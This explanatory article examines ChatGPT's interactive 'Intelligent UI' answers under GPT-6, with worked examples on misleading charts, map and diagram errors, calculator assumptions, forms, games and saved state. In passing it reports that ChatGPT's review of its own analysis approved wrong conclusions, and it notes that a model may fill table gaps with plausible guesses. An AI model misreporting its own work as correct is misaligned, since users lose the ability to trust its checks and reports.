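As an example with invented times, suppose someone asks which of three museums to visit on Monday, and the model needs 4 seconds to think, 6 to search the web and 10 to write. If it does these in order, the answer starts after 10 seconds and is complete after 20. If it instead thinks for 2 seconds and then writes an introduction and the outline of a table, the answer starts after 2 seconds but is still complete only after 20, because the remaining thinking, searching and writing take another 18. The model could finish sooner only if it did some of the work at the same time, such as searching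 while it wrote the introduction.

Interleaving works well with a description that starts with the layout. GPT-6 could put a table of three museums on the screen, then look up their opening hours and fill in the cells. But it would be choosing the layout before it had the facts. If the search showed that two of the museums were closed on Mondays, a table would no longer make sense, and the user might already be reading it.

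A model can correct a written answer in its next sentence, but correcting a table already on the screen requires a way to change or remove it. Vercel's JSON-Render describes an interface as a list of changes in a standard format called JSON Patch, which includes commands for replacing and removing parts. Some of the extra tokens in this longer format therefore give the model a useful ability. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-6 can remove a component after it has appeared.

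OpenAI reports that in its internal tests, GPT-6 at the Instant level began answering questions that needed a web search 44% sooner on average than GPT-5.6 Instant. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 at Extra High began answering as soon as GPT-5.6 did at Medium, so people who used Medium can now choose a higher reasoning level without waiting longer for the first words.

The 44% figure measures how much sooner the answer begins, and a model can begin sooner by writing something before the search results arrive. 虎嗅网 described it as an increase in the speed of search responses, which makes it sound as if the search itself had become faster. It also implies a smaller reduction in the wait. If the old wait was 10 seconds, an answer that begins 44% sooner appears after 5.6 seconds, while a 44% increase in speed would reduce the wait only to about 6.9 seconds.

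Neither result measures how long it takes to complete an interface. An answer could begin after 2 seconds with "Here are the three museums" and have no working table for another 18. The results also don't show whether the first words were useful or whether later findings contradicted them. Extra High could still finish later than Medium, even though they start at the same time. Both results compare GPT-6 with GPT-5.6, so they may not hold for GPT-6.2.

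Two other measurements would be more informative for interactive answers: the time until the user can operate the first control and the time until the interface stops changing. Both would matter to someone about to tap a button, because a late component can push the button down the screen and put something else under their finger.

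## Charts, maps, comparisons and interactive diagrams

The software that assembles an interface can check that a chart's values are numbers, but not that they are correct. Readers have to check that themselves, and a visual can make it harder because a guess looks as definite as a fact. GPT-6 can write "about" or "probably" before a doubtful figure in a sentence, but a bar in a chart has to end at a specific value, and a pin on a map has to mark a specific place.

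### Charts

If a paragraph lists twelve monthly electricity bills, a reader could easily miss that March's bill was double February's. In a line chart, March stands out immediately. To make the chart, the model has to supply a value and a label for each month, the unit, and the chart type.

Before Intelligent UI, ChatGPT could already turn data and comparisons into charts on mobile and the web, as LatestLY's *ChatGPT New Feature Update* (2026) reported in June.

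If a ready-made component draws the bars, their lengths should match the numbers the model supplied. But the chart can still give the wrong impression. Suppose two dishwashers score 96 and 98 in a test, and the chart's vertical axis starts at 95. The second bar is three times as tall as the first, so the second dishwasher looks three times as good, although its score is only about 2% higher.

For two values *a* and *b* and an axis that starts at *s*, the second bar is (*b* − *s*)/(*a* − *s*) times as tall as the first. The exaggeration grows quickly as the start of the axis approaches the lower value:

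| Axis starts at | Height of the bar for 96 | Height of the bar for 98 | Second bar compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 98 | 1.02 times as tall |
| 90 | 6 | 8 | 1.33 times as tall |
| 95 | 1 | 3 | 3 times as tall |
| 95.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 times as tall |

Both numbers are correct in every row, so checking them against the source wouldn't reveal the problem. The reader has to notice that the heights and the numbers don't match. Bar charts should normally start at zero because people compare the lengths of the bars. Line charts don't have to, and a fever that raises body temperature from 37 °C to 39 °C would be almost invisible on one that did.

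Missing data is harder to see. *ChatGPT Intelligent UIを試す* (2026), a Japanese tutorial by AI実用ラボ, shows how to check a table and chart from ChatGPT against the original figures. It uses five invented sales entries from two shops. The main shop took ¥120,000, ¥95,000 and ¥130,000 on three consecutive days, a total of ¥345,000. The station shop took ¥80,000 and ¥60,000, a total of ¥140,000. The tutorial gives these as expected totals, not test results, and the sums are correct.

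However, the station shop has no entry for the third day. The main shop sold about 2.5 times as much in total, but only about 1.6 times as much per recorded day (¥115,000 against ¥70,000). If the station shop was closed that day, both comparisons are accurate, but one measures total sales and the other measures sales per open day. If someone forgot to record the sales, the station shop's total is too low. Showing zero for the third day on a line chart would mean making up a figure, while leaving a gap would at least prompt the reader to ask about the missing entry.

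ChatGPT may miss its own mistakes when asked to check its work. *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* (Rosidi, 2026) found that ChatGPT's review of its analysis fixed a row count but approved two wrong conclusions. The test took place a month before Intelligent UI and involved only three datasets, so it doesn't show how often GPT-6 makes such mistakes. But it is a reason not to treat the model's approval as an independent check. Unlike a row count, the right conclusion about the two shops depends on why an entry is missing.

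### Side-by-side comparisons

Side-by-side comparisons, another of OpenAI's examples, are useful mainly because they cover the same points for every option. A paragraph can describe one electric car's long range and another's ample luggage space without mentioning the first car's luggage space, and the reader may not notice the omission, which a table would show as an empty cell.

A table comparing four cars on six features needs 24 facts, and the model may not find them all. It can mark a missing fact "not found", which is useful to the reader, or fill the gap with a plausible guess, which makes the table look better.

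Accurate figures in a table may not be comparable. For example, a table might list one car's range as 500 km, from the European test, and another's as 450 km, from the American test, which usually gives lower results. If the European test gives results 15% higher, the second car's European range would be about 518 km, so the table would put the cars in the wrong order even if each number came from a reliable source. The same problem occurs when a table mixes prices with and without tax, or weights with and without a battery.

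A comparison can also leave out whole rows. Pathak (2026), in *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, asked for a Formula 1 app and got a sleek one with a schedule, the next race and some news. But the driver standings stopped after third place, and the remaining standings and the full schedule were on the official website. Pathak noticed immediately because anyone who follows the sport knows there are more than three drivers. A person comparing health insurance may not know which policies exist, so they could easily mistake the best three in ChatGPT's table for the best three on the market.

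### Maps

A road-trip map shows which stops are close together and which detours are worth making. A written itinerary can list the same stops in order without showing that the fourth is next door to the first. The model or a connected service has to supply the map with each stop's location, the order of the stops and the roads between them.

Locations usually consist of two numbers, latitude and longitude. Lisbon is at about 38.7, −9.1, where the minus sign means west. If the model omits the minus sign, the pin lands in the sea south of Sardinia, and if it swaps the two numbers, the pin lands in southern Tanzania. Those errors are obvious, but smaller ones are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. Changing the latitude by 0.1 moves a pin about 11 km, which is enough to put a campsite in the wrong valley but hard to see on a map of the whole country. The model could also choose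 the wrong one of two towns with the same name.

The lines between pins need checking too. Bristol and Cardiff are about 40 km apart in a straight line, but that line crosses the Severn estuary, and the drive is about 70 km. If ChatGPT joined the stops with straight lines and estimated times from their lengths, it would underestimate the driving time for every day of the trip. Detours can also be longer than they look, since a waterfall 25 km off the route adds 50 km if the only way back is the same road.

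Pathak also asked for a food-focused three-day trip to Goa. ChatGPT returned three tabs, with a timetable for each day, details of the places and suggestions for what to order. It then asked which areas and activities Pathak preferred and refined the plan. Pathak found this quite useful. But a correctly placed map pin can mark a restaurant that has closed, and the review doesn't mention checking whether the places were open or the timetable was realistic. The review is therefore better evidence for the format than for the plan itself.

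Brilliant Maps' *23 Examples Of AI Being Dumb When It Comes To Making Maps* (2025) collected much worse maps that had circulated online, including ones of the largest religion in each European country and the favorite smell in each US state. It concluded that AI still couldn't make accurate maps from scratch. Most of the examples came from an account that posts AI mistakes as humor, so they don't show how common such mistakes were. They also predate Intelligent UI by about a year.

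The maps seem to be generated pictures, with the model drawing the borders and lettering itself. An app that uses stored map data should get the borders right, but it would still need facts to fill them in. For the map of smells, nobody is likely to have reliable data on Wyoming's favorite smell, but a map of all 50 states looks unfinished if Wyoming is blank.

### Diagrams of how things work

A diagram of a bicycle shows at a glance that the chain runs from the pedals to the back wheel. With prose alone, a reader who doesn't know what a derailleur is has to imagine its shape and position. OpenAI's demonstration includes a clickable seven-speed bicycle, for which the model has to supply the shapes and their positions, an explanation of each part, and a link from each clickable area to its explanation. A tab for each group of parts, such as the gears or the brakes, would keep the labels from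 crowding the picture.

A broken link is fairly easy to spot, because the user clicks on the brake and reads about the saddle, but a mistake about the gears can look normal. For example, the diagram might label the largest rear sprocket (toothed wheel) as the fastest gear, when it is the slowest and is used for climbing hills. With 42 teeth on the front sprocket, a 14-tooth rear sprocket turns the wheel 42/14 = 3 times for each turn of the pedals, while a 28-tooth one turns it only 1.5 times.

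The diagram could also be accurate but show a different type of bicycle from the user's. Some seven-speed bicycles have seven sprockets and a derailleur that moves the chain between them. Others have one sprocket and gears inside the rear hub. A general written explanation can mention both types, but a single drawing has to show one. Someone trying to repair a hub gear could spend a while looking for a derailleur the bicycle doesn't have.

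A user can check a mechanical diagram by following the movement through it. On a bicycle, the pedals turn the front sprocket, which pulls the chain, which turns the back wheel. If two neighboring parts don't connect, something is missing or in the wrong place. If the diagram uses tabs, the user may have to open more than one to see the whole sequence.

### The Monty Hall problem as something to play

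Some explanations are easier to believe when readers can try them. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three, though many people think it makes no difference because two doors remain.

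The reason is clear from the three equally likely positions of the car. Here the contestant has chosen door 1:

| Car is behind | Host opens | Staying | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or 3 | Wins | Loses |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | Loses | Wins |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | Loses | Wins |

An interactive version would let the reader play the game and keep count of the wins. Some people need this more than the table because they can follow each row and still not believe the result. The model has to supply the doors, a random position for the car, the host's rule and the scoring.

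But a short game can mislead the player even when everything works. Over 30 rounds, always switching wins 30 × 2/3 = 20 times on average. The standard deviation, which measures how much the total typically varies, is √(30 × 2/3 × 1/3), or about 2.6. About two-thirds of runs end with 18 to 22 wins. In about one run in 23, however, switching wins no more than half the rounds, and the player might conclude that it doesn't help. With ten rounds, switching wins no more than half in about one run in five.

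A fault in the host's rule would be harder to notice. Suppose the simulated host opens one of the other two doors at random, and the program quietly discards any round that reveals the car. Out of 300 rounds, the player's first choice is right in about 100. In the other 200, the host reveals the car about half the time, so the program discards about 100 rounds. Switching wins only about half of the 200 that remain. The game would look the same, but switching would appear to make no difference.

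Playing 30 rounds might not expose this fault, because the faulty game averages 15 wins and a correct game occasionally produces the same result. Over 300 completed rounds, the faulty game averages 150 wins and a correct one averages 200, with standard deviations of about 9 and 8, so their results would hardly ever overlap. A button that plays hundreds of rounds would therefore be more useful than detailed drawings of the goats. The best explanation would also include the table, since a simulation can show that switching wins more often but not why.

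### How to check a visual

OpenAI hasn't published error rates for GPT-6's charts, maps or diagrams, and it didn't list accuracy among the qualities it evaluated. Reviews like Pathak's cover only a few requests, so readers have little to go on except the visual in front of them. These checks are worth the time when a mistake would cost something:

1. Find the source and date. If the data came from the user, compare the visual with the original. Otherwise, ask ChatGPT for its sources and open the one behind the most important figure. Pathak's Formula 1 answer included a note that it wouldn't update itself, but a visual without such a note can be just as old.
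2. Check the units and what each number measures. Look for miles mixed with kilometers, monthly prices next to yearly ones, and results from different tests.
3. Read both axes. Besides a vertical axis that doesn't start at zero, look for uneven gaps in time. If 2010, 2020, 2025 and 2026 are the same distance apart, the last year's change will look much slower than it was.
4. Count the items. A chart of a year's spending needs 12 months, and a map of the European Union needs 27 countries. Ask whether a blank or a zero means "none" or "unknown".
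5. Recalculate the number that matters most. If a chart doesn't show the exact values, ask for them in a table. The table may repeat the chart's mistakes, but it is easier to compare with the source.
6. Look up places and routes somewhere else. Search for each stop in a separate map app and check its opening hours on its own website. Then get directions for the actual day of travel, because a mountain road that is open in July may be closed in December.

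Someone curious about bicycle gears can skip most of these steps, but at least the last one is worth doing before paying for three nonrefundable hotel rooms.

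## Calculators, recipe planners, forms and games

A calculator is harder to check than a chart. A chart shows one set of numbers, which a careful reader can check in full, but a calculator has to be right for any numbers the user might enter.

A display becomes a tool when the user can change an input and a rule recalculates the output. For instance, the table of monthly savings for the £1,800 trip is a display. It becomes a tool if the user can enter eight months and get £225, using the rule that the monthly saving is the cost divided by the number of months.

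*GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) presents these tools as something ChatGPT can make quickly when a task comes up. OpenAI hasn't explained whether the app does the calculation itself or sends each new value to the model and waits for a reply. If the result changes while the user is still dragging a slider, the app is almost certainly doing the calculation, because a reply from the model would take longer.

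The app should do the arithmetic, because a language model occasionally makes multiplication errors that ordinary software doesn't. GPT-6 then only has to get the rule right, but a wrong rule can make every answer wrong, even though the answers will still be consistent with each other.

### Asking for a tool

"Make a bill splitter" may be enough to get a tool, but it leaves GPT-6 to guess how the user wants to calculate the tip. A more useful request includes the assumptions:

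> Make a bill splitter for five people. The food and drink came to $186.40 before tax, and the tax is 8%. Let me change the tip, and calculate it on the amount before tax. The shares must add up to the exact total.

The tip is the only control in this request because it is the only thing the group hasn't decided. The group can't change the tax rate, so a slider for it would only let someone move it by accident. The rate should still be visible so that someone can notice if it is wrong.

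People often leave out assumptions because they don't realize they are making them, and ChatGPT can help by asking. When Pathak tried the trip planner, it asked about areas and activities, then offered a budgeting tool for two people, which Pathak hadn't requested but found very useful. But ChatGPT can only ask about gaps it detects, so it is worth adding "list your assumptions next to the result" to any request involving money.

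### A Sunday roast for six or ten

One of OpenAI's launch demonstrations was a planner for a Sunday roast. The planner recalculates the shopping list when the user changes the number of guests, according to Лазовский's *В ChatGPT появился «умный интерфейс» с калькуляторами и мини-играми прямо в чате* (2026), a report on the Russian site Лайфхакер. The planner also includes a cooking schedule with a checklist of tasks.

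This example uses hand calculations, not ChatGPT's output. Suppose a recipe needs 2.4 kg of bone-in lamb for six people, or 400 g each. For ten people, a recipe planner multiplies by 10/6 and gets 4.0 kg. The same factor works for the potatoes and carrots.

Multiplying by 10/6 doesn't work for the cooking time. One traditional rule for roasting is 20 minutes per 500 g plus another 20 minutes, which gives 116 minutes for the original joint. If the planner scaled that too, the larger joint would get 193 minutes and would probably be overcooked.

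The center of the meat cooks as heat travels in from the surface. In the simplest theory of heat flow, the cooking time grows with the square of the thickness, while the weight grows with the cube if the joint's shape stays the same. A joint that weighs 10/6 as much is therefore only about 1.19 times as thick and takes about 1.4 times as long (1.19²), or 163 minutes.

The host could also buy two 2.0 kg joints and roast them side by side. Each is slightly thinner than the original joint for six people, so the lamb would be ready sooner, even though there is more of it.

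| Method | One 4.0 kg joint | Two 2.0 kg joints |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the time by 10/6 | 193 minutes | 193 minutes |
| 20 minutes per 500 g of each joint, plus 20 | 180 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Heat-flow theory | 163 minutes | 103 minutes |

The theory assumes the same shape, oven temperature and starting temperature. A real 4 kg leg may be longer than a 2.4 kg one but not much thicker, and so need less extra time than the theory predicts. Two joints may take longer than predicted if they crowd a small oven. A meat thermometer is more reliable than any estimate, but the cook still needs an estimate to know when to start.

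A planner has to calculate the schedule backward from lunch. If everyone eats at 1:30 pm and the lamb rests for 20 minutes, the original joint goes in at 11:14 am. By the theory's estimate, one 4.0 kg joint goes in at 10:27 and two smaller ones at 11:27. If the planner updated the shopping list but not the schedule, the cook would start the large joint 47 minutes late. Лазовский mentions recalculation only for the ingredients, so anyone using such a planner may want to move the guest control and check whether the times change too. If they don't, the user can ask ChatGPT to link the times to the number of guests and add a choice between one joint and two.

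Rounding errors can build up if the planner calculates each new amount from the last rounded one. Suppose a dessert for six needs two eggs, and the planner rounds to the nearest whole egg. Lowering the number of guests from six to one, one at a time, reduces the recipe to one egg. Raising it again adds an egg for each guest, so the dessert for six ends up with six eggs. The planner should always calculate from the original recipe and round only the amounts it shows.

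A timed checklist may include a timer, which is worth testing before use. Pathak asked for a coffee-brewing companion and got one with presets, adjustable quantities and a tasting journal, but the timer didn't work, even after ChatGPT rebuilt the tool. Pathak still liked the calculator and the illustrated steps, and could imagine asking for a guide to a single coffee. Someone cooking a roast could likewise use ChatGPT to plan the meal and the phone's own timer for the countdown.

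### Savings over 30 years

A savings calculator has no unreliable oven, but it has more hidden assumptions. The usual formula for the final balance is:

*F* = *P*(1 + *i*)ⁿ + *C* × ((1 + *i*)ⁿ − 1)/*i*

*P* is the starting amount, *C* is the deposit at the end of each month, *i* is the monthly return and *n* is the number of months. The first part is what the starting amount grows to. The second part adds up the deposits and the returns each one earns after it is made. The first deposit earns returns for almost the whole period, while the last earns nothing.

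Suppose someone starts with $10,000 and adds $300 a month for 30 years, with a return of 6% a year compounded monthly. The monthly return is 6%/12 = 0.5%, and there are 360 months. The starting amount grows to about $60,200 and the deposits to about $301,400, for a total of about $361,600, of which the person paid in $118,000.

But "6% a year" can also mean that money grows by exactly 6% over a full year, which is called the effective annual rate. The monthly return is then 1.06^(1/12) − 1, or about 0.487%, and the total falls to about $349,800. Both calculations are valid, and the difference of almost $12,000 comes entirely from the meaning of "6%". The slider would show the same number either way.

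| Assumption | Balance after 30 years |
|---|---|
| 6% compounded monthly, deposits at the end of each month | $361,600 |
| The same, with deposits at the start of each month | $363,100 |
| 6% as the effective annual rate | $349,800 |
| 5% compounded monthly, roughly the effect of a 1% annual fee | $294,400 |
| The first balance in today's money, with 2.5% inflation | $172,400 |

The timing of the deposits hardly affects the result, so a calculator doesn't need a control for it. The fee costs more than $67,000, so it probably should have one. Inflation makes the largest difference. At 2.5% a year, prices roughly double in 30 years, so $361,600 will buy only what about $172,400 buys now. A calculator that shows only the larger number makes the pension look about twice as valuable as it is.

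The deposits also lose value, so by the end $300 buys only as much as $143 does today. Someone who raised the monthly deposit by 2.5% each year would finish with about $456,200, or $217,500 in today's money. This may be closer to what people do as their pay rises, but GPT-6 has no evidence that a user plans to do this unless they mention it or ask for a control to set the yearly increase.

A user can also enter the return in the wrong form. If the field expects "6" for 6% and someone types "0.06", the calculator uses 0.06% and gives about $119,200. That is barely more than the person paid in, but it looks like a reasonable amount of savings. Showing total deposits next to the balance would make the mistake easier to see.

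Even a correct calculator can make users too confident about the return. Real investments don't earn 6% every year, and a fall just before retirement does more damage than the same fall in the first year, when there is less money to lose. Trying 3%, 6% and 8% at least shows how much the result depends on the return, which the user doesn't control.

On 2 October, Free and Go users in the US also began getting Finances, a separate ChatGPT feature that connects to their financial accounts. OpenAI hasn't said whether a generated calculator can take its starting balance from those accounts. If a balance appears that the user didn't type, it's worth checking where it came from.

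### Splitting a restaurant bill

The bill splitter was the most successful of Pathak's four tools. ChatGPT made it in a couple of seconds, with controls for the tip and the number of people, and an option for unequal shares. Pathak wondered who needed it, since Apple's Siri can already split a bill from a photo, but thought it would suit people who don't want Apple Cash or an app full of ads.

The arithmetic is simple, but people still have to agree on what they are calculating. Take the request from earlier, with $186.40 of food and drink, 8% tax and a 20% tip:

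| | Tip on the amount before tax | Tip on the amount after tax |
|---|---|---|
| Food and drink | $186.40 | $186.40 |
| Tax | $14.91 | $14.91 |
| Tip | $37.28 | $40.26 |
| Total | $238.59 | $241.57 |

The second tip is $2.98 higher, or about 60 cents for each of five people. Both methods are common in the US, so the tool should show which one it uses. A 20% tip after tax is the same as a 21.6% tip before tax.

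A worse mistake is adding tax that is already in the bill. If $186.40 was the receipt total, the food and drink cost $172.59, and the total with a 20% tip before tax should be $220.92. A splitter that adds the tax again collects $17.67 too much. The number alone doesn't show whether tax is included, so the input needs a label such as "subtotal before tax".

The tool also has to handle rounding. Dividing $238.59 by five gives $47.718. If everyone pays $47.72, the total is a cent too high, and if everyone pays $47.71, it is four cents short. Instead, four people should pay $47.72 and one should pay $47.71. The cent itself hardly matters, but shares that don't add up to the total make people wonder what else is wrong with the tool.

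If the shares are unequal, the group also has to decide how to divide the tip. Suppose the bill includes $45 of wine and one of the five didn't drink. The remaining $141.40 comes to $28.28 each, and the four drinkers add $11.25 each for the wine. If tax and tip are proportional to each person's share, the nondrinker pays about $36.20 and the others about $50.60. If the whole bill were split equally, the nondrinker would pay $11.52 more. The group could instead share the tip equally because the waiter served everyone. GPT-6 can build either version, but it can't tell which one the group thinks is fair.

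### Forms

A form collects answers to use later. The easiest way to judge one is to check what each question will change. A roast planner with a field only for the number of guests will suggest 4.0 kg of lamb for ten. If it also has a field for the number of vegetarians and the user enters two, it can reduce the lamb to 3.2 kg and add another main dish. The guests' surnames wouldn't change the plan, so the form should leave them out.

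Even "number of guests" is ambiguous, because a host who invites ten people has to feed eleven. "How many people will eat?" would avoid the problem. Dates can be ambiguous too, since 03/04 is 3 April in Britain and March 4 in the US. An empty allergies box could mean that nobody has any or that the host forgot to ask, so the form needs separate options for "none" and "don't know yet". Generated forms are especially prone to these faults because nobody may have seen the form before the user fills it in, whereas a company can test its form before customers use it.

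What users enter in a tool could stay there, go to the model as part of the conversation, or go to another company. Pathak's answers to the trip planner must have reached the model, because ChatGPT used them to revise the itinerary. A simple calculator might keep its numbers in the app, while a plugin's form may send entries to the company behind the plugin. Because these tools can look much alike, it is safer to assume that anything typed into a form in ChatGPT becomes part of the chat.

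Passwords and full card numbers don't belong in a generated form, even if it has a field for them. Medical details are harder to leave out, because they may be the reason someone wants the form. Someone preparing for a doctor's appointment can record symptoms and dates but leave out their full name and insurance number. On 20 October, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which people can hide behind a PIN, but locking a chat doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether OpenAI can use it to improve its models.

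The last thing to check is whether a form's button sends a real request. A generated form can show "Your table is booked" even if it isn't connected to a booking system, so an email from the restaurant is much better evidence. Conversely, someone who is only trying out the buttons on a plugin's form may send a real request.

### Games

Reviewers soon tried old games. TechRadar's *Forget downloading apps* mentions a test of Pac-Man and Pong. *ChatGPT can now create games you can play right inside a conversation* (2026), a TechRadar article that the site Ghanamma republished, describes a test of five classics, each followed by a modified version.

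A twist on a familiar game may be harder to build than the game itself. Pong has been around since 1972, and GPT-6 was probably trained on many versions of its code, but a new rule can affect parts of a game that the user doesn't think to mention. Suppose someone asks for tic-tac-toe in which the first player to get three in a row loses. The program has to reverse the result and also change how the computer plays. If it changes only the result, the computer will keep trying to complete a row, which now loses the game.

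Tic-tac-toe shows how a game's winning condition can fail. There are eight winning lines: three rows, three columns and two diagonals. If the program leaves out one diagonal, people can play for a while before anyone notices. The program should also check for a win before it checks whether the board is full. Otherwise, it will call the game a draw when a player completes a line by filling the ninth square.

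Good players would rarely discover this second fault, because their games nearly always end in real draws. If both players choose squares at random, however, about 23% of games end with a win on the ninth move, so careless play is a better test. It also helps to try moving twice in a row, choosing an occupied square and continuing after someone has won, because playing by the rules doesn't show whether the program enforces them.

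In a maze game such as Pac-Man, the player wins a level by eating every dot. If the model walls off a dot, the game looks normal but nobody can finish the level. The simplest check is to ask for a version without ghosts and try to clear the maze.

Controls depend on the device. A game that uses the arrow keys won't work on a phone unless it also has on-screen buttons, and on a laptop those keys might scroll the conversation instead of moving the player. Speed can also depend on the screen. If a program moves the ball in Pong by 5 pixels at every screen refresh, the ball travels 300 pixels a second at 60 refreshes a second and 600 at 120, so the game may be easy on one device and almost impossible on another. A better program moves the ball according to how much time has passed.

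Professional developers have better ways to find such faults. OpenAI's *Playco cut manual fixes 50% prototyping games with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company whose software lets AI models play the games they are building, run tests and correct bugs. Playco made three game prototypes with Astra and reported half as many manual fixes as with the previous model. OpenAI chose to publish this customer story, which gives only the percentage. People still had to fix some things by hand, even with software made for testing and a stronger model than the one behind Intelligent UI.

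OpenAI hasn't said that GPT-6 plays a game in Chat before showing it to the user. If something breaks, a specific description such as "I completed a diagonal on the ninth move and the game called it a draw" gives the model more information than "it doesn't work". Another attempt may not help, as Pathak's timer shows, but a broken game of Pong wastes little more than a few minutes.

### Testing a generated tool

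A faulty savings calculator can cost users money, so it is worth testing briefly before anyone relies on it. Users can start with a case whose answer they already know, then try zero, where many formulas fail, and then a value far outside the normal range.

| Test | Roast planner | Savings calculator | Bill splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known case | 6 people: 2.4 kg of lamb | Nothing to start, $100 a month for 2 months, 12% a year: $201 | $100 among 4, no tax or tip: $25 each |
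| Zero | 0 people: no lamb and no cooking time | $10,000 and $300 a month for 30 years at 0%: $118,000 | 0 people: a request for a valid number |
| Extreme value | 60 people: 24 kg in several joints | The same deposits at 60%: about $680 billion, preferably with a warning | 1 cent among 5: one person pays it |

The known case for the savings calculator can also reveal its assumptions. With 12% interest compounded monthly and $100 deposited at the end of each month, the balance after two months is $201, because only the first deposit has earned 1%. If the calculator shows $203.01, it assumes deposits at the start of each month, and if it shows $200.95, it treats 12% as the effective annual rate.

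At a return of 0%, the savings formula divides zero by zero. A calculator that uses it without a separate rule for this case will show an error or a blank instead of the correct answer, which is the sum of the deposits. The traditional roasting rule also fails at zero, giving 20 minutes for no lamb. It can still work for a normal joint, but it is unreliable for a very small one.

An extreme value tests whether the tool flags answers that no longer make sense. A planner could correctly work out that 60 people need 24 kg of lamb, then give a nine-hour roasting time for a single joint, even though no butcher sells one that large. The formula does give $680 billion at 60%, but a warning would help someone who meant to type 6.0 and missed the decimal point.

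Finally, users can ask ChatGPT to show the formula, with the meaning and unit of each input. This can expose a mistake that the other tests miss, such as a tip calculated on the total after tax. But the formula in ChatGPT's reply may differ from the one the tool uses. To check, users can work through the written formula with realistic numbers on an ordinary calculator, then compare the result with the tool's result for the same numbers.

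## How interactive answers keep and refresh their data

A calculator that passes every test on Monday can still lose its numbers by Tuesday if ChatGPT doesn't save its state.

Digital Matters reported that OpenAI's help article on Intelligent UI promises saved state only for some components. Checklists can keep their state when the chat is refreshed, but state doesn't carry over between chats.

Reloading a web page clears its working memory. If a checkbox in an interactive answer is still ticked after a reload, the tick must have been saved outside that memory, either in the browser's storage or on OpenAI's servers. A tick saved only in a laptop's browser won't appear on the user's phone.

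Checklists are fairly easy to save because each item is either ticked or not, but a slider setting or a half-finished game may not survive a reload. In the earlier savings calculator, lowering the return from 6% to 3% reduces the final balance from about $361,600 to $199,400. If a reload reset the slider to 6%, the calculator would show the larger balance again with no sign of an error, which would be more dangerous than showing a blank calculator.

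Flashcards are easier to find again because they are in the user's library as well as the original chat. OpenAI doesn't mention anything similar for calculators or checklists in its launch entry for Intelligent UI. Someone who asks for "my packing list" in a new chat may get a new list with different items and no ticks, and will have to reopen the old chat to find the original.

### Where an entry can be stored

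OpenAI gives outside developers much more detail about state. Its *Add UI to your MCP server*, a guide to adding interfaces to plugins, divides state into three kinds. (MCP is a standard for connecting AI models to other software.) The guide doesn't describe Intelligent UI, but any interactive answer also has to manage state. The last column applies the three kinds to an imaginary packing plugin.

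| Kind of state | Where the developer should keep it | How long it lasts | Packing plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business data | The developer's server or another service | Long term | The items and whether the user has packed them |
| Temporary display state | The interface itself | While that copy of the interface is active | Which category is open |
| State needed across chats | Storage the developer controls | Across chats and devices | A preference for sorting items by bag |

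In the recommended design, ticking "passport" sends a request to the developer's server. The server checks the request, updates its list and sends the new version back for the interface to show. The list remains on the server even if the interface disappears.

ChatGPT also gives plugins a small store for display state, but each displayed copy of an interface has its own store, and OpenAI warns developers not to use it for lasting storage. If a developer kept the list's ticks there anyway, a user who asked to see the list again could end up with two copies in one chat, one with six ticks and one with none. Intelligent UI might have the same problem if it stores state in a similar way.

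A checkbox can also stay ticked without GPT-6 being able to read it. In a plugin, the interface has to send a selection to the model before the model can use it. For interfaces that work with images, developers can make some state visible to the model and keep the rest private, and the user sees the same buttons either way.

The person who asked OpenAI for a workout card in *Feature request* most wanted ChatGPT to use the recorded weights and pain levels when it adjusted the next workout, not just keep them on the screen. They also wanted to be able to change the card by clicking or by writing a message. Mark G., replying for OpenAI, passed the idea to the team as a request. The exchange shows what this user thought ChatGPT lacked before Intelligent UI.

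Users can test whether ChatGPT can see which items they have ticked. On a list of 20 items, they can tick six that don't form an obvious group, then ask ChatGPT which ones are ticked. There are 38,760 ways to choose six items from 20, so a correct answer is very unlikely to be a guess. If the answer is wrong, they will need to type anything ChatGPT needs to know into the chat.

### When the interface returns without its data

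Restoring an interactive answer requires both the interface and the data inside it. In *ChatGPT App widget becomes blank after refreshing the conversation webpage*, an undated thread on OpenAI's community forum, developers reported that plugin widgets, which are small interfaces, worked at first but went blank after a page reload.

One developer reproduced the fault with two unrelated apps and recorded what their widget received after a reload. The data containers were still there but empty, so a check that they existed passed, and the developer lost hours as a result. The same apps recovered properly in another company's software, so the fault was probably in ChatGPT.

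The developer restored the interface by storing its design separately from the result of the request, in a place that ChatGPT reloads when someone reopens the chat. The data was still missing, so the widget had to request it again from the developer's server. If the original request had booked a table, repeating it could book a second one, so the developer advised limiting automatic repeats to requests that only read information.

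These reports concern plugins, and they don't show how often the fault occurs or whether Intelligent UI has it too. They still give users a reason to look closely at a restored answer, because a checklist that has kept its items but lost its ticks looks the same as a new one.

### Updating part of an answer

Reloading a chat should bring back the same answer, but sometimes the user wants newer information in it. OpenAI doesn't explain in its launch entry how Intelligent UI handles this, or whether it can update one part of an answer without changing the rest.

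An answer might contain a weather forecast above a packing list. If the app can update the forecast separately, the list stays as it is. Otherwise, ChatGPT might have to rewrite the whole answer, which would take longer and could lose the user's ticks on the packing list.

OpenAI uses a dice roller to show plugin developers how to update a widget in place. The roller's "Re-roll" button requests a new number and puts it in the existing widget, so ChatGPT doesn't have to reload the widget.

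OpenAI also advises these developers to separate fetching data from showing it, because ChatGPT may otherwise redraw the interface too often. In one of its examples, a property search can't filter by school zone. If the user asks which homes are in a particular zone, the model narrows down the results before the plugin shows them.

An Intelligent UI answer may not update by itself, according to the note on Pathak's Formula 1 app. A user who needs current figures should ask for them and check the date.

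Changing the interface itself can cause problems in old chats. Suppose a plugin shows a swinging pendulum. Its first version stores only the pendulum's length, and the second also needs the strength of gravity. A chat from before the change has no value for gravity, so the new version might show an error. The developer can avoid this by keeping the old version or by filling in Earth's gravity. OpenAI advises developers to put an incompatible new interface at a new address, and to number the versions of stored data so that updates don't break existing conversations. Fixes may also be slow to reach old chats. The developer in the thread on blank widgets warned that existing conversations kept using the old interface until someone refreshed the app in ChatGPT's settings.

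OpenAI also wants plugins to remain useful in apps that can't show their interfaces. ChatGPT should still finish the task in text, for example by explaining how a pendulum's length affects its swing. This fallback can't help when the pendulum displays normally but swings at the wrong speed, because the app can't detect the error.

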